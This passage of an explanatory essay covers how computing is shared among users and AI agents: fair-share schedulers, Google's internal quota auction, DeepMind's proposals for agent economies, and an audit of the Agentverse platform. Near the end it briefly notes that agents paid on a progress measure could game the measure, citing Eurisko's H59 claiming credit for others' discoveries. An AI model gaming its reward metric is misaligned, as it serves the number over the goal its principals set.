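These totals measure how much of their dominant resources users can use and don't account for how much their work matters. The rule would treat a support agent with a customer waiting the same as an archive agent working overnight. An operator can give the support agent more weight, but then every user has a reason to claim that their work is urgent.

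The scheduler is also vulnerable to fake accounts. If the processor-heavy user in the example registers twice, it gets 80 percent of the processors instead of 67 percent and runs 2.4 tasks instead of 2. The scheduler still needs a reliable way to identify users.

*Multi-tenancy in Datacenters* (Stoica and Ghodsi, 2018) describes the rule as the de facto standard in Hadoop and Mesos, two systems for managing clusters. Twitter used it on a Mesos cluster of around 10,000 machines. The paper also reports that when a company divides its cluster among departments and then among teams, some of Hadoop's versions of the rule can leave machines idle and others can starve users. In one example, a department entitled to half the cluster got only a third.

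### Google's market for machine quotas

Google experimented with a market inside the company instead. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes how engineering teams traded long-term quotas for processors, memory and disk space. Administrators had previously set these quotas by hand. *ERA* (2017) explains that guaranteed quotas provide no real sharing, because the operator must always keep each user's allotment available.

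Google gave the teams budget dollars to trade with each other and with the company. The trades went through a clock auction:

1. Each team lists the packages it would accept and the most it would pay, or the least it would take if it is selling.
2. The auction starts at the reserve prices. A simple program picks the cheapest acceptable package for each team, or drops out if every package costs too much.
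3. The auction raises the price of every resource for which demand exceeds supply.
4. These steps repeat until there are no shortages. Everyone then trades a given resource at the same price per unit.

Suppose two clusters each have 10 processors for sale, with starting prices of $1.00 per processor in the first and $1.50 in the second. One team needs 10 processors in the first cluster, and another needs 10 in either cluster. Both initially ask for the first cluster, so its price rises in steps of 20 cents. At $1.60, the flexible team switches to the second cluster, and the auction ends.

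Google set the reserve prices to steer teams towards emptier clusters, using the formula

reserve price = cost × weight,

where the weight is above 1 for an overused resource and at most 1 for an underused one. If a processor costs $10, for example, weights of 1.8 and 0.7 would give reserve prices of $18 in a crowded cluster and $7 in a quiet one. The weight rises most steeply in nearly full clusters, because Google had little reason to move teams between clusters that were both half empty.

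Google's clock auction took only a few minutes to compute with about 100 bidders and 100 resources. Google rejected VCG payments because they would have been too hard to compute and would not have given everyone the same price. The clock auction doesn't try to find the most valuable allocation, and it might never end in contrived cases where teams both buy and sell.

Google ran six auctions over several months. Most purchases were in underused clusters, and most sales were in overused ones. Some large teams sold their quotas in overused clusters and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay because moving would have meant rebuilding their software. Administrators would have struggled to work out how much work moving would take for every team.

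The bids also moved closer to the market price. The median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid fell from 0.92 percent to 0.25 and then 0.09 percent across three of the auctions. Stokely and colleagues see this as a sign that teams were learning the market prices. But it is not evidence that teams bid their true values, because a team that does so will often have a limit well above the price. The marketplace showed provisional prices while bidding was open, so teams could bid slightly more than they expected to pay.

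Teams could also gain by asking for less. Suppose 10 processors are for sale at a reserve price of $1 each. One team wants all 10 and values each at $5, and another wants 5 and values each at $4. If both bid honestly, the first team gains $10, because it pays about $40 for processors it values at $50. If it asks for only 5, there is no shortage, and it gains $20 by paying $5 for processors it values at $25. Total welfare falls from $50 to $45 because the other 5 processors go to the team that values them less.

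Stokely and colleagues did not report teams doing this, but they saw other strategic behaviour. In the early auctions, some buyers bid arbitrarily low, hoping to win because Google had spare machines and no reserve prices. Some sellers asked for very little, confident that competition among buyers would raise the price. As prices diverged between clusters, teams increasingly looked for profits from one auction to the next. Google responded by redesigning its budgeting process to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates.

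Stokely and colleagues report better use of machines overall, but they don't measure how much value the market added over the old quotas. The results are preliminary and come from the people who built the system.

### How much a common employer helps

Google's market avoided several problems of open markets because everyone worked for the same company. Google knew who the bidders were, supplied the machines and controlled the currency. A team could not keep its budget dollars for itself, and if it paid too much, the money went to another part of Google. The company had little reason to rig prices, because the revenue would be in a currency it had issued itself.

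The trades were also large and infrequent, because teams bought long-term quotas instead of bidding for every job. This kept the overhead small compared with the value of each trade.

A common employer therefore helps explain why Stokely and colleagues report no stolen money or fake machines. Teams still pursued their own interests, as the low bids and hoarding show. A company whose AI agents share its machines would have the same advantages, but its agents could split requests and test bidding strategies far faster than Google's engineers could.

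### Economies of AI agents

Agents that work for different companies have no common employer to set the rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider what could set the rules instead. They classify agent economies by whether they are designed or emerge without a plan, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is.

A research simulation with play money is planned and sealed off from the human economy. Google's quota market was also planned, and it was nearly sealed off because its budget dollars bought only computing inside the company. Tomašev and colleagues expect current trends to produce a vast, unplanned agent economy that is closely connected to the human one. A crash like the stock market crash of May 2010 could then spread from agents to people's savings and jobs.

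They therefore suggest giving agents a separate currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money. But they acknowledge that a completely sealed economy "would be useless", because agents have to buy and sell things that people want.

Partial sealing limits both the damage from a theft and the usefulness of the market. Suppose agents can together convert at most $1 million of their currency into dollars each day. If a thief creates $50 million in false balances, the operator has time to notice before more than $1 million leaves. But honest agents that earn $5 million in a day need at least five days to pay their principals in dollars. A higher limit would shorten that wait but let the thief take more.

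People may also get around the limit. Shneidman and colleagues note that when operators of online games tried to keep their currencies closed, players set up their own exchanges. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single participant controls how permeable an economy is. A company that keeps its own agents behind a strict boundary can't stop its competitors' agents from trading freely.

### Equal budgets and proof of personhood

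Tomašev and colleagues also want to prevent people with better agents from getting most of the resources. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed dividing resources through an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. In their version, each person's agent would bid for computing time, data or tools.

The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, which means that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, anyone who preferred what another person ended up with could have bought the same things.

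Tomašev and colleagues recognise, however, that equal budgets don't produce equal bargaining skill. In Project Deal, every participant had $100, but those represented by the stronger model got better prices. Users also started with equal resources in the market that Ghodsi and colleagues compared with their scheduling rule, but a user could still gain by exaggerating its needs. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need another way to get a share.

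A person with two identities would get two budgets. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. Worldcoin does this by scanning people's irises, and BrightID checks their connections to people it has already verified. These checks would make fake identities much harder to create, but they would not stop someone from paying other people for the use of their budgets.

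The proposal uses signed credentials to establish reputation. A marketplace could certify that a seller had completed a sale, and later buyers could check the signature, although the sale might still have been between linked wallets. Regulators could revoke dishonest agents' credentials and might ban trade with unregistered agents. Identity deposits would give agents more to lose by being dishonest.

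The most ambitious proposal is a "mission economy", which would pay agents for progress on a public goal such as slowing climate change. Agents would then have a reason to improve whatever measure determines their pay, whether or not doing so advanced the goal. Eurisko's H59 did much the same when it added its name to other heuristics' discoveries. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say designers would need to choose the goals and rewards carefully.

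### Proposals and a working platform in 2026

*AgentCity* (2026) sets stricter requirements and argues that an economy with many principals is ungovernable unless it meets all of them. Humans must write basic rules that agents can't change, and rewards and penalties must align each agent's interests with the common goal. The economy must also keep a permanent record of important actions, and anyone must be able to read the rules and check that the system follows them.

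Even if all four are necessary, they may not be enough. For example, the public record of x402 payments doesn't show which wallets share an owner. Tests of governance graphs provide some evidence for fixed rules with automatic penalties, but only in a small simulated market.

*Governance by Design* (2026) argues that marketplaces should check agents' skills before listing them instead of waiting for a security incident. It cites tool squatting, in which attackers register deceptive tools, as evidence that buyers can be at risk before they choose a seller. It also calls for a standards body to settle conflicts and manage changes to shared protocols. Such a body would need competing platforms to cooperate.

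Much of this is still missing in practice, as on Agentverse, a platform run by Fetch.ai and its partners. Its agents can charge for services and pay each other in ordinary money, USDC or the platform's own token, so its economy is highly permeable. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that more than 36,000 agents had registered by early 2026.

Dey and Viradecha examined the 204 functions that Agentverse's documentation offered to outside software. Only 29 worked fully with an ordinary access key, and another 15 needed special authentication or settings. They list 62 missing capabilities, including security controls and economic tools. Agentverse stores passwords and other secrets by account instead of by agent, which makes it harder to isolate agents with the same owner from each other.

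This audit identified features the platform lacked but did not measure any resulting harm. Some of the missing features, such as better search and longer-term memory, are conveniences, so the total of 62 is not a count of security flaws.

### Who controls the market and who pays when it fails

The main ways of selling computing to agents differ in who can enforce the rules:

| | Posted prices | Internal auction | Open agent market |
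|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Customers the provider accepts | Teams or agents of one organisation | Often anyone with an account or wallet |
| What someone must verify | The model, speed and amount of computing delivered | Budgets, bids and actual use of machines | Identities, payments, delivery and reputations |
| Who can halt trading | The provider | The organisation | Each platform or payment company, for its own part |
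| Who bears losses | Customers if the service is poor, the provider if machines stand idle | The organisation, although one team may lose to another | The cheated party, unless escrow or a deposit covers the loss |

In an internal auction, the organisation that can stop the trading also bears most of the losses. Google, for example, had good reason to fix its budgeting process because hoarded quotas wasted its own machines. A provider with posted prices has a weaker incentive to fix a poor service because its customers bear much of the loss, although they can switch to another provider.

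In an open market, a platform may earn fees on every trade while its users bear the losses from fraud. Even a platform that wants to stop a crash can halt only the trades it handles. If agents respond to a halt by moving to another platform, the crash may spread there. Platforms could agree in advance to halt together, but each would gain customers by staying open while the others closed.
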